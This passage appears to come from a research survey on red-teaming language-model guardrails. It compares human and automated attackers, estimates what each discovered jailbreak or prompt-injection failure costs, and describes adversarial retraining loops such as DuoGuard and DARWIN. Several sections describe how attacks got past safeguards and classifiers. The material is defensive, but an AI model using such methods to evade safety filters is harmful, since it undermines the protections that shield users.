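This is good evidence that the model reached failures the human writers hadn't, but not that it found more kinds of failure overall. The model wrote half a million questions, and a larger collection will contain more phrases. Perez and colleagues also didn't count the phrases that worked for people but were missing from the model's questions. They sorted the model's successful zero-shot questions into 100 clusters, but they chose that number in advance, so it isn't a count of distinct failures.

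The comparison also put the people at a disadvantage in other ways. Their conversations ran over many turns, so they could steer a chatbot gradually, but the test used only their first questions. They had also never talked to the chatbot being tested.

The judge may also have skewed the comparison, because Perez and colleagues had trained their classifier on the same human dataset and it may have been more accurate on replies to human questions than on replies to the model's. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A judge's mistakes can distort a comparison of two attackers in the same way.

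### People working with a model's suggestions

A model can also help a person attack another model. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages. The target model answered by picking out part of the passage. Workers could ask a second model for a suggested question, then use it, edit it or ignore it. Three other workers checked each question, and in the adversarial settings the writer earned a bonus for every valid question that the target got wrong.

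Bartolo and colleagues varied the assistant's training data, whether it also suggested answers, and how it chose among its questions. It could offer the most likely question, the one the target answered with the least confidence, or the one the target answered worst. The table shows the unaided baseline and four of the fifteen assisted settings with a bonus.

| Setting | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the target | Seconds per confirmed failure |
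|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Fastest writing | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Highest fooling rate | 56.3 | 9.53% | 785 |
| Least time per failure | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |
| Slowest writing | 72.1 | 5.20% | 1,776 |

The paper's headline figures are a 37.4% gain in speed and a fooling rate more than five times as high. These come from the second and third rows, so no single setting achieved both. The fourth row comes close: people wrote 28% faster and fooled the target five times as often. In that setting, the assistant had learned from questions that people wrote to fool earlier models, and it suggested the questions that the target answered worst. Some kinds of help slowed people down, probably because the suggestions were harder to work with, but even then each confirmed failure took much less time.

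Most of the gain seems to come from which questions the assistant suggests. In another group of settings, workers had no bonus or other reason to fool the target model. Without an assistant, 0.63% of their questions fooled it. When the assistant suggested questions that the target answered badly, the rate was 4.02%, more than double the rate for unaided workers who were trying to fool the target.

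None of the twenty settings tested the assistant without a writer, so the experiment can't show how much the writers added. But the arrangement is attractive for attacks on classifiers, because the model can search for texts that the target seems to get wrong and the person can throw out those it got right. Redwood's paraphrases worked similarly, except that people labeled the texts without editing them.

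### Security challenges

No study published by late 2026 appears to have compared people with a language model at finding failures in a guardrail on its own. Bukharin and colleagues asked people to judge attacks on reward models, but not to write any. The large recent comparisons tested related targets, chatbots and AI agents. Agents are language models that can use tools such as email.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 public challenges. A typical challenge was to make a chatbot reveal a secret that its instructions told it to protect. People who used a program to send attempts at a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for people who typed every attempt by hand. These programs did not necessarily use a language model.

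Counting successes per attempt reverses the ranking. People who used automation averaged 472.5 attempts per challenge, and those who worked manually averaged 8.0. (The paper gives these as averages per session, but they add up to its total only as averages per person and challenge.) People solved about one challenge per 680 attempts with automation and one per 17 without. Manual successes were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones.

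Neither ranking compares the two methods fairly. As Mulla and colleagues note, nobody writes a program for a challenge that takes five minutes by hand, so automation is used on harder challenges, which makes it look slow and wasteful. But people who write programs are probably more skilled and determined than the average visitor, which makes automation look successful. In more than half of the automated cases, the person had also tried by hand.

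In one of the study's two worked examples, a program extracted hidden data from a database assistant on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small variations that few people would have had the patience to try. In the other, a person got a different chatbot to reveal its secret on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a game.

### A crowd against a search program

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, compared people with a model at attacking AI agents through prompt injection. Several of the defenses were guardrails that screened what the agents read. To succeed against these, an attack had to get past the guardrail and get the agent to follow the injected instructions.

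The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with cash prizes. The automated attacker was a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. In the 29 scenarios that both sides attacked, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

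This compares one run of the search with many people. If 100 people each had an independent 5% chance of succeeding in a scenario, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues expect that the search would do considerably better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot from run to run.

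Success per attempt would have been even more misleading. The contest ran the same task with and without a guardrail called PromptGuard, and for five of the six agents, submissions succeeded more often with the guardrail in place. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A guardrail is very unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the mix of submissions must have changed. Competitors earned more for shorter prompts, so they had a reason to keep resubmitting shortened versions of an attack that already worked. Other submissions came from beginners or were spam.

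An attempt takes a person more effort than it takes a program. A program can make hundreds of attempts while a person thinks about one, which is why Redwood measured its contractors' work in minutes per failure.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), published nine months after that contest paper, reports the opposite result. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. OpenAI tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of the arena from an earlier public contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). GPT-Red, which had not trained on any of the scenarios, succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for people.

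OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on either side. If all scenarios were equally hard, an attacker with a 13% chance of success per attempt would need only 13 attempts at each to succeed in 84% of them. Real scenarios differ, and in the original contest some combinations of model and goal had no successful attacks, so extra attempts would help less than this suggests. The gap is large enough that GPT-Red is very likely the better attacker here, but the two percentages don't show how much better it is.

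GPT-Red learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which it trained at the same time as the defenders, a varied group of language models. In each practice scenario, it controls one part of what a defender reads, such as an email, a web page banner or the output of a tool. It gets a reward when it causes a valid failure. The defenders get a reward for ignoring the planted instructions and completing the original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything.

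As the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning rewards, so GPT-Red has to find another. An attacker trained against a fixed target can repeat the same attack indefinitely, as Perez and colleagues' attacker did with its questions about being invisible.

The labels come from the design of the scenario. In the technical paper *GPT-Red* (2026), some defenders have to keep a PIN secret and others have to convert text into a fixed format. A program can check both tasks, but a similar attacker for a harm classifier would need another source of labels.

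OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, after which they succeeded much less often. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are placed in a message to the model rather than in material it reads. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of direct attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time and now works less than 10% of the time.

The 84% and 0.05% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scenarios and concerns indirect injections, while the second is an average over attempts. Even at 0.05% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success.

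### Will people fall behind?

The difference between the two contests may partly reflect better attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target chatbots. They fine-tuned the attackers to stop refusing to attack, then gave each up to 25 attempts per harmful request. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve and dropped quickly once the target's score passed the attacker's.

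From this they forecast that any attacker with fixed abilities, including a person, will become less effective as targets improve. The curve fits the models well, apart from four early Llama models that were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Extending it to people is more speculative, because no people took part and the forecast represents a human attacker by an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, which does not directly measure skill at deceiving a chatbot.

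Guardrails have to use little enough compute to run on every message, and the version of PromptGuard in Nasr and colleagues' contest has only 86 million parameters. If greater capability makes guardrails harder to break, as it does with chatbots, people could keep finding failures in such small models long after they stop finding them in the best chatbots.

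## What each discovered failure costs

An attacker that finds many failures is still a poor choice if each one costs too much. The average cost of a confirmed, new failure is

$$\frac{F}{N} + \frac{w + q + \ell}{p}$$

Here $F$ is the cost of training the attacker, and $N$ is the number of confirmed, new failures it finds. The second fraction is the cost of the attempts per failure, where $w$, $q$ and $\ell$ are the average costs of writing an attempt, running the target on it and labeling it, and $p$ is the chance that an attempt produces a confirmed, new failure. To count, an attempt has to fool the target, a labeler has to confirm that the target's verdict is wrong, and the failure must not repeat an earlier one. If the chances of these are 20%, 50% and 50%, $p$ is 5%, and each failure takes 20 attempts on average.

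People need little training but may spend many minutes on one attempt, so the cost of writing attempts, $w$, dominates. A prompted model needs no training and often writes an attempt for less than a cent, so labeling is usually the largest cost. Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases, for instance, took nearly five human labels per confirmed failure. A trained attacker has a large upfront cost, $F$, but this is spread over more failures as the attacker finds them, so labeling eventually becomes the largest cost.

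The cost of each discovered failure also includes the unsuccessful attempts. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) gives the example of a search for software bugs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The run that found the best-known bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full thousand runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost roughly $400 to $800.

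### Redwood's human attackers

The best record of the human effort needed to find each failure is the injury-classifier study by Ziegler and colleagues. A language model fine-tuned on fan fiction took three sentences of a story and generated the next one. A 304-million-parameter classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced a new injury or made an earlier one worse. Even a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death.

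If the classifier rejected a continuation, the language model wrote another, so false alarms did little harm. Redwood could therefore reject any continuation that scored above about 0.2%. This threshold rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but people liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

Redwood attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it after each. First, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. Redwood then used the GPT-3 paraphrases. Finally, contractors rewrote existing snippets with a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the score. Clicking on a word brought up replacements from another language model, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

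| Training data | Snippets | Labeled as injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories, selected to contain more injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by contractors | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Every classifier trained on the same number of snippets, with the attacks replacing some of the ordinary ones.

Redwood had contractors attack the classifiers at the strict threshold to measure how long each failure took to find. In the main experiment, each contractor worked on one classifier a day, without knowing which. The web page recorded their hours and stopped counting after five idle minutes. Two other people labeled each rewrite, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the average working time per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

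| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After all three kinds of attack | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Retraining the classifier roughly doubled the time contractors took to find a failure, and the tool cut that time by more than a third. Even with the tool, contractors took longer to find a failure in the retrained classifier than they had without the tool before retraining.

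The failures also became less serious. One researcher rated ten snippets per classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The worst snippet that fooled the original classifier implied that a character had just lost his only hand. The worst for the final classifier showed a woman in the afterlife noticing her father there, which implies that he had died too. The sample was small, and the contractors' skill partly limited how serious the failures were, since Redwood's own researchers got more explicit injuries past the classifier with the same tool. Still, time per failure probably understates how much harder the classifier had become to fool.

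This improvement did not appear on ordinary text, where every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set. Measuring this required two labels for each of 100,033 snippets. If each label took 15 seconds, the labeling took more than 800 hours, or over 400 hours for each of the two injuries the final classifier missed.

### Human attacks on deployed guardrails

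Failures in the guardrails that protect commercial chatbots cost far more to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes a program in which people tried to make guarded Claude models answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high-risk failure is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

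| Guardrail | Attempts | High-risk failures | Attempts per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for flagged cases | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the last system. At an assumed $25 an hour, finding its one failure cost about $43,000, although the successful attack took 30 hours, or $750.

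The trend in the last column is less certain than it looks. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards along the way. The figures aren't comparable with Redwood's figures in minutes, because each failure here is a method that works on most of the questions, while each of Redwood's is a single misclassified text.

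### What automated attacks cost

*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) gives an unusually detailed cost breakdown for an automated attacker, though the attacker targets chatbots. A coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates attacks, and three LLM judges vote on whether each attack succeeded. One run attacked four models with moderate safety training, and the other attacked two with stronger safety training.

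| | Moderate safety training | Strong safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | $0.70 | $2.57 |
| Running the targets | $18.30 | $17.90 |
| Judging | $22.01 | $54.04 |
| Measuring similarity | $0.06 | $0.28 |
| Total | $41.07 | $74.78 |
| Attempts | 1,341 | 5,097 |
| Confirmed successes | 579 | 258 |
| Cost per success | $0.07 | $0.29 |

The two runs cost $115.85 together, not counting the coding agent itself. Judging accounted for 54% of the cost in the first run and 72% in the second. An attempt on the better-trained models cost half as much (1.5 cents compared with 3.1), but the success rate fell from 43% to 5%, so each success cost four times as much.

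Even 29 cents may be an underestimate. The judges' results on two sets of human-labeled replies imply that they wrongly confirm about 3.6% of harmless replies. In the second run, they confirmed only 5.1% of attempts. At the same error rate, about 70% of that run's 258 successes would be false, and each real one would have cost nearly a dollar. The error rate was probably lower, because these models mostly refuse and a plain refusal is easy to recognize.

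The table also counts attacks that worked only once. When Gautam and colleagues resent the successful prompts, the prompts worked about 29% of the time on one of the better-trained models and 43% on the other. Attacks on classifiers avoid this problem because a classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time.

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports a cost of 6.7 cents per attack on a chatbot, with the attacker accounting for 31%. That figure excludes the cost of the study's three judges, and judging was the largest expense for Gautam and colleagues.

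Published costs for attacks on classifiers and reward models are rare. Sultana and colleagues attacked GPT-4o with two methods. Dividing each method's cost per input by its success rates gives 2 to 6 cents per success for the cheaper method and 7 to 15 cents for the other. These figures exclude the cost of having people check the labels.

The published figures for reward models are mostly for computing time. Bukharin and colleagues report that ordinary training takes 224 hours on A100 graphics processors (GPUs), with 32 for the reward model and 192 for the chatbot trained against it. Two rounds of Adv-RM raise the total to 672 hours. The extra 448 hours go to two attackers, at 192 hours each, and two retrained reward models, at 32 each, so finding the failures takes six times as much computing time as retraining on them.

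Beigi and colleagues report that training their attacker and auditor took about 72 hours, and acknowledge that their method also needs more tuning than simpler ones. Checking a judge for known flaws takes much less compute. Lyu and colleagues audited their LLM judges in about 12 hours on one small GPU, while a single reinforcement learning run against a judge averaged 4.8 hours on a much larger GPU.

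### A worked comparison

Suppose an hour on an A100 costs $2 and an hour of a contractor's time costs $25. The contractor rate is a guess, because Redwood hired its labelers through another company and didn't know their hourly pay.

One round of Adv-RM uses 192 GPU-hours to train the attacker, which comes to $384. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the resulting pairs to the training data, so each pair cost about 38 cents. Redwood took 13 to 44 minutes per failure, which comes to $5.42 to $18.33. On these figures, each of Redwood's failures cost 14 to 48 times as much as a pair from the trained attacker.

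But other people had checked Redwood's failures, while Bukharin and colleagues retrained on their pairs without human labels. Suppose a person needs three minutes to compare two long responses, at a cost of $1.25, and confirms 79% of the pairs, the lowest rate in Bukharin and colleagues' human evaluation.

| What the price includes | Cost per Adv-RM failure |
|---|---|
| Attacker training only | $0.38 |
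| One human label per pair | $2.07 |
| Two human labels per pair | $3.65 |
| Two labels, and half the confirmed failures are repeats | $7.30 |

Labeling adds much less to the contractors' cost per failure. If reading a short snippet takes half a minute, two labels per rewrite add about 50 cents, bringing the total to between $5.90 and $18.80 per failure. When both methods include two labels, the trained attacker is only about 1.6 to 5 times cheaper. If half the failures it finds are repeats and none of the contractors' are, it costs more per distinct failure than contractors who need 13 minutes for each one.

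The price of computing hardly matters at that point. With two labels per pair, halving the price of a GPU-hour would save only 24 cents per failure. The number of failures the attacker finds matters more. At these prices, training the attacker is cheaper than hiring the 13-minute contractors only if it finds more than about 140 confirmed, new failures.

The comparison is rough because the two projects attacked different kinds of evaluators. It also leaves out the cost of the second reward model and of tuning. Bukharin and colleagues tried three weights for the second model's score, and training a separate attacker for each would triple the $384.

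### Spending less on confirmation

A cheap first test can reduce the number of expensive ones. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of finding an attack that gets past a commercial chatbot's safeguards on at least 75% of harmful requests in a subject such as chemical weapons. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and runs about 100 more only if at least half succeed. For the two weakest chatbots, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this costs $102 to $581 per reliable attack, depending on the chatbot and the subject, compared with $719 to about $6,200 if every candidate gets the full test.

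A cheap model can also screen texts before a person labels them, at the risk of discarding the failures that are hardest to recognize.

People can also raise $p$ without writing each attack by hand. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 worked reliably on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations guided by experts, 385 worked reliably on Grok and 231 on Gemini. Expert guidance made a candidate 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The dollar estimates are for random search, so they don't include the experts' time.

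### Why the price rises

As the target improves, a smaller fraction $p$ of attempts fools it, and the cost of writing and running enough attempts to find one failure rises in proportion to $1/p$. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a reliable attack by random search at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no reliable attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

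Confirming each real failure also takes more work as real failures become rarer, because false confirmations don't become rarer with them. Suppose a person reviews every case that an automatic labeler confirms, which includes 90% of real failures and 1% of other attempts. The formula from *Agentic Security* then gives 1.1 reviewed cases per real failure if one attempt in ten is real, 2.1 if one in a hundred is, and about 12 if one in a thousand is.

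As duplicates become more common, each new flaw takes more confirmed failures to find, even when the target stays the same. If a target has 50 flaws, each equally likely to cause the next confirmed failure, finding the first 25 takes about 34 confirmed failures on average. Finding all 50 takes about 225, including 50 for the last flaw alone. Real flaws aren't equally easy to hit, so the rare ones take even more.

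Timm and colleagues build duplicates into their estimate by replacing the number of successful attacks with an effective number,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} v_i v_j \rho_{ij}}$$

where $v_i$ is the chance that attack $i$ passes both tests and $\rho_{ij}$ measures how far attacks $i$ and $j$ use the same techniques, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. Ten equally good attacks with nothing in common count as ten. If every two of them overlap by half, they count as only 1.8.

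A high success rate can hide a lack of variety. In one of Gautam and colleagues' experiments, the coding agent could add new attack templates but not change how the program used them. Over five rounds, the share of attacks that differed clearly from recent ones fell from 68% to 23%, while most attacks kept succeeding. Each new template restored variety for only a round or two. In the $74.78 run, two techniques produced 97% of the successes, so the cost was about $37 per technique, compared with 29 cents per successful attack.

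More examples of a known failure can even do harm. Bukharin and colleagues got the best chatbot by adding about 1,000 Adv-RM pairs to the reward model's training data. Adding more made the chatbot worse, which they attribute to the attacks' lack of variety.

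## Retraining attacker and classifier in rounds

Once a classifier catches the attacks in its training data, more attacks of the same kind won't fool or improve it, so the attacker has to change too. Several teams therefore update the attacker and classifier in turn, which makes the process a game between the two.

### The game and the loop

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, write the game as

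$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_\phi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The attacker $p_\phi$ takes a text with a known label $y$ and rewrites it as $\tilde{x}$. The classifier assigns the correct label probability $p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{x})$. The expression in square brackets is the classifier's usual training loss. Training the classifier lowers this loss, and training the attacker raises it, subject to the KL penalty.

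The formula assumes that the new version of a text keeps the old label, so in practice a labeler removes texts whose label no longer fits. The game also adds two steps to the basic loop of attack, labeling and retraining. The developers mix the new texts with older examples and harmless ones before retraining the classifier, and afterwards they update the attacker using its successes and failures.

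The first attackers were people. Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds with crowdworkers. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds on the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. Models trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test than models trained on examples that people wrote without a model to fool.

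### What goes into the training mix

A classifier trained only on the newest attacks may stop catching older ones. Deng and colleagues avoid this by retraining their classifier, DuoGuard, from its base model in every round, on all the data collected so far. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production and retrains in the same way. Restarting from the base model lets developers discard a bad round without leaving any trace of it in the model, but the training set keeps growing. Shang and colleagues, who train guards for AI agents, instead continue training from the previous version and replay a selection of old examples.

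The training data includes harmless examples to prevent false alarms. Attackers often hide a harmful request in an unusual format, such as a story or a piece of code. If only harmful requests appear in these formats during training, the classifier can learn to flag the format itself. Zhu and colleagues' retrained classifiers had this problem until the researchers added harmless requests in these formats to the training data.

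*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker that disguises harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They measured the effect of disguising harmless requests by leaving that step out. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail let through, first for everyday questions about the physical world and then for the harmless part of JBB-Behaviors, which tests whether guardrails block too much.

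| Harmless requests in training | Everyday questions | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| Included and disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| Included but not disguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| None | 58.2% | 25.0% |

The versions that blocked more harmless prompts also caught more harmful ones. A developer who looked only at missed attacks would have chosen one of the worse guardrails.

The right balance also depends on how the current classifier fails. Ming and colleagues' guardrail caught only 42.6% of harmful requests for help with gambling. On requests framed as role-play, it caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. The examples it gets wrong are therefore mostly harmful for gambling and mostly harmless for role-play, and training on those alone would make it overcorrect.

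To correct for this, the guardrail classifies every new example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guardrail gets it wrong at least once or its average confidence is 0.8 or less. Ming and colleagues keep all the hard examples and add some easy ones. For the label the guardrail handles better, they add up to half as many easy examples as there are hard ones, and for the other label, up to a quarter as many.

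| Examples kept | F1, gambling | F1, role-play |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 | 97.3 | 98.5 |
| Hard ones only | 90.1 | 89.4 |
| Hard ones, with most easy ones for the label handled worse | 94.0 | 97.3 |
| Hard ones, with most easy ones for the label handled better | 98.6 | 98.4 |

The chosen mix did about as well as the full set with 31% to 44% fewer new examples. Keeping only the failures that an attacker finds lowered performance by 7 to 9 points.

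### An attacker that stays the same

The simplest version of the loop never updates the attacker. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model without safety training generate prompts and replies of each kind. Other programs translated, paraphrased and disguised these examples. Anthropic then gave the language model descriptions of known jailbreaks and had it write new attacks around the forbidden requests, including long prompts and multi-turn conversations. The classifiers were trained on all of this, along with a pool of harmless text.

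A chatbot guarded by the resulting classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% for the chatbot alone. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the automated attacks contributed.

Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier, stricter prototype. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it and found no jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. One report seemed to succeed, but the cause was a bug that retraining the classifier would not have fixed. The bug let up to 128 more tokens through after a classifier had flagged the reply.

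### Changing the attacker's weights

Deng and colleagues train their attacker by updating its weights, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red. The attacker is an 8-billion-parameter model without safety restrictions, and the classifier has 0.5 billion parameters. They wanted a guardrail for English, French, German and Spanish, but 81% of their 2.06 million starting examples were in English. For each example, the attacker writes eight new prompts in a chosen language, with separate instructions for harmful and harmless ones. A copy of the attacker without this training rates how harmful each prompt is, and the prompt is kept only if the rating fits the intended label. Prompts that the classifier gets wrong are added to its training data.

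The attacker learns through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. The preferred prompt fools the classifier and has a rating that fits its label. The other prompt usually has a rating that fits its label too, but it fails to fool the classifier. If no such prompt exists, one that fooled the classifier but has the wrong rating can take its place, which discourages the attacker from fooling the classifier by changing the label.

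With the classifier held at version $n$, the ideal attacker writes each new text with probability

$$p_{\phi_{n+1}}(\tilde{x} \mid x, y) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{x} \mid x, y)\;\, p_{\theta_n}(y \mid \tilde{x})^{-1/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the original text. As in other training with a KL penalty, the attacker favors texts that earn a high reward, here those whose correct label gets a low probability. The ideal classifier responds by matching the frequencies of the labels. If the attacker produces the same sentence three times from harmful examples and once from a harmless one, the classifier gives it a 75% probability of being harmful.

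Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing alone. It exists because the objective is convex in the classifier's probabilities and concave in the attacker's. They also prove that alternating ideal updates converge to the equilibrium if

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\delta\,\beta\,\gamma^{\,1+1/\beta}} < 1$$

The proof assumes that the number of possible texts is finite, that each text has a probability of at least $\alpha$ of appearing, and that the classifier always gives each label a probability of at least $\gamma$. The constant $\delta$ is a lower bound on the sum that turns the attacker's formula into probabilities.

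This condition is extremely hard to meet. With $N$ possible texts, $\alpha$ can be at most $1/N$, and with two labels, $\gamma$ can be at most 0.5, so $\beta$ has to exceed $8N$. Since $N$ is astronomically large for ordinary text, the KL penalty would hold the attacker almost exactly at the reference model, and it could barely adapt to the classifier. The experiments used $\beta = 0.01$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the updates may still converge at that setting, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do. Even at equilibrium, the classifier would be optimal only against the texts that this attacker writes.

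The practical results don't depend on the theorem. After two rounds, DuoGuard averaged an F1 of 74.9 on six English benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard did better on two of the benchmarks, and DuoGuard's starting data included the training sets of two others.

DuoGuard improved most in Spanish and German, largely in the first round, when only 13% of the new prompts were in English. The classifier had seen few examples in the other languages and would probably have improved with any reasonable ones, so the gains may not be due to the attacker's skill. A round took about 74 hours on high-end processors: 48 to generate prompts, 16 to train the attacker and 10 to retrain the classifier.

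### Letting a store of strategies grow

Qi and colleagues argue that repeatedly fine-tuning an attacker takes a lot of compute and can make it forget attacks that used to work. They keep the weights of their 7-billion-parameter attacker fixed and give it a store of written strategies for disguising a request. The store grew from 50 strategies to 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining or altering existing strategies, and from revising failed ones.

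A new strategy enters the store only if it differs enough from those already there and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small chatbot. This test isn't ideal for choosing strategies to attack a guardrail, because it excludes those that get past the guardrail but fail against the chatbot.

If one strategy fails, the attacker applies another on top of it, up to three in total. It picks the next strategy using a table of how well each one has worked after each of the others. Two hundred strategies allow eight million sequences of three, although many of these probably work the same way.

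The guardrail, DARWIN-Guard, starts as Qwen3Guard, an existing 8-billion-parameter guardrail. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(G_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{CE}(G_\theta(x),\, y)\big]$$

where $G_\theta$ is the guardrail, $x$ is an original request, $\tilde{x}$ is its disguised version, and CE is cross-entropy, the same kind of loss as in the game. The term with $\tilde{x}$ teaches the guardrail to see through disguises, and the term with $x$ maintains its accuracy on plain requests. Qi and colleagues give both the same weight by setting $\lambda$ to 1.

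For each request, the attacker tries up to 20 disguises and stops at the first one the guardrail misclassifies. If none works, the last one goes into the training data anyway. Another model removes disguised requests whose task or label has changed. Each of the 20 rounds uses 500 examples, half disguised and half plain, and only 50 of them are harmful.

DARWIN-Guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard and 89.0% for YuFeng-XGuard, the next best guardrail tested. It passed nearly 100% of harmless prompts on six standard benchmarks, but these contain exam questions and everyday reasoning problems, which a guardrail should almost never block. On two sets of harmless prompts chosen because guardrails tend to block them, it passed 97.6% and 80.0%.

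The controls help explain the improvement. All of them used the same budget and the same number of training examples.

| Source of the attacks | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| One fixed dataset from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks each round, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
| Growing store, no feedback from the current guardrail | 91.7% |
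| Growing store with feedback | 95.0% |

With the same 200 strategies, writing new attacks against the current guardrail added 2.9 points over training on a fixed dataset. Letting the strategy store grow in response to the guardrail added another 2.5 points. Growing the store without that feedback did slightly worse than starting with all 200 strategies, so a larger store isn't enough by itself. The differences are modest, and Qi and colleagues list only one random seed for training, so the ranking could change in another run.

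Shang and colleagues studied the same question with AgentPolicyForge, their system for agent guards. Their attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also has fixed weights. It retrieves strategies from a store of short notes on how past attacks worked and when to use them. Each round starts from 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks. The attacker words each harmful task in four ways, which makes 500 attempts including the harmless tasks. After filtering, 130 to 170 examples per round remained for training, including old ones and, where available, harmless actions that the guard had wrongly blocked.

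A new strategy normally enters the store only if it succeeds with actions that the old store could not get past the guard, and these gains outnumber any lost successes. Strategies that only match the old store's success count can also enter, as experiments. The store grew from 18 to 25 strategies between the fourth and eighth rounds, and the last two rounds added none.

In a control run, the store stayed at its original 18 strategies. The guard rates each action on a five-level scale and normally blocks only actions rated at the top level. The table also gives error rates for a stricter rule, under which a request to verify or modify an action blocks it too.

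| Guard | Attacks missed | Harmless tasks blocked | Attacks missed, strict rule | Harmless tasks blocked, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.63% | 3.55% | 3.18% | 14.58% |
| Ten rounds, frozen store | 10.84% | 6.73% | 2.80% | 12.52% |
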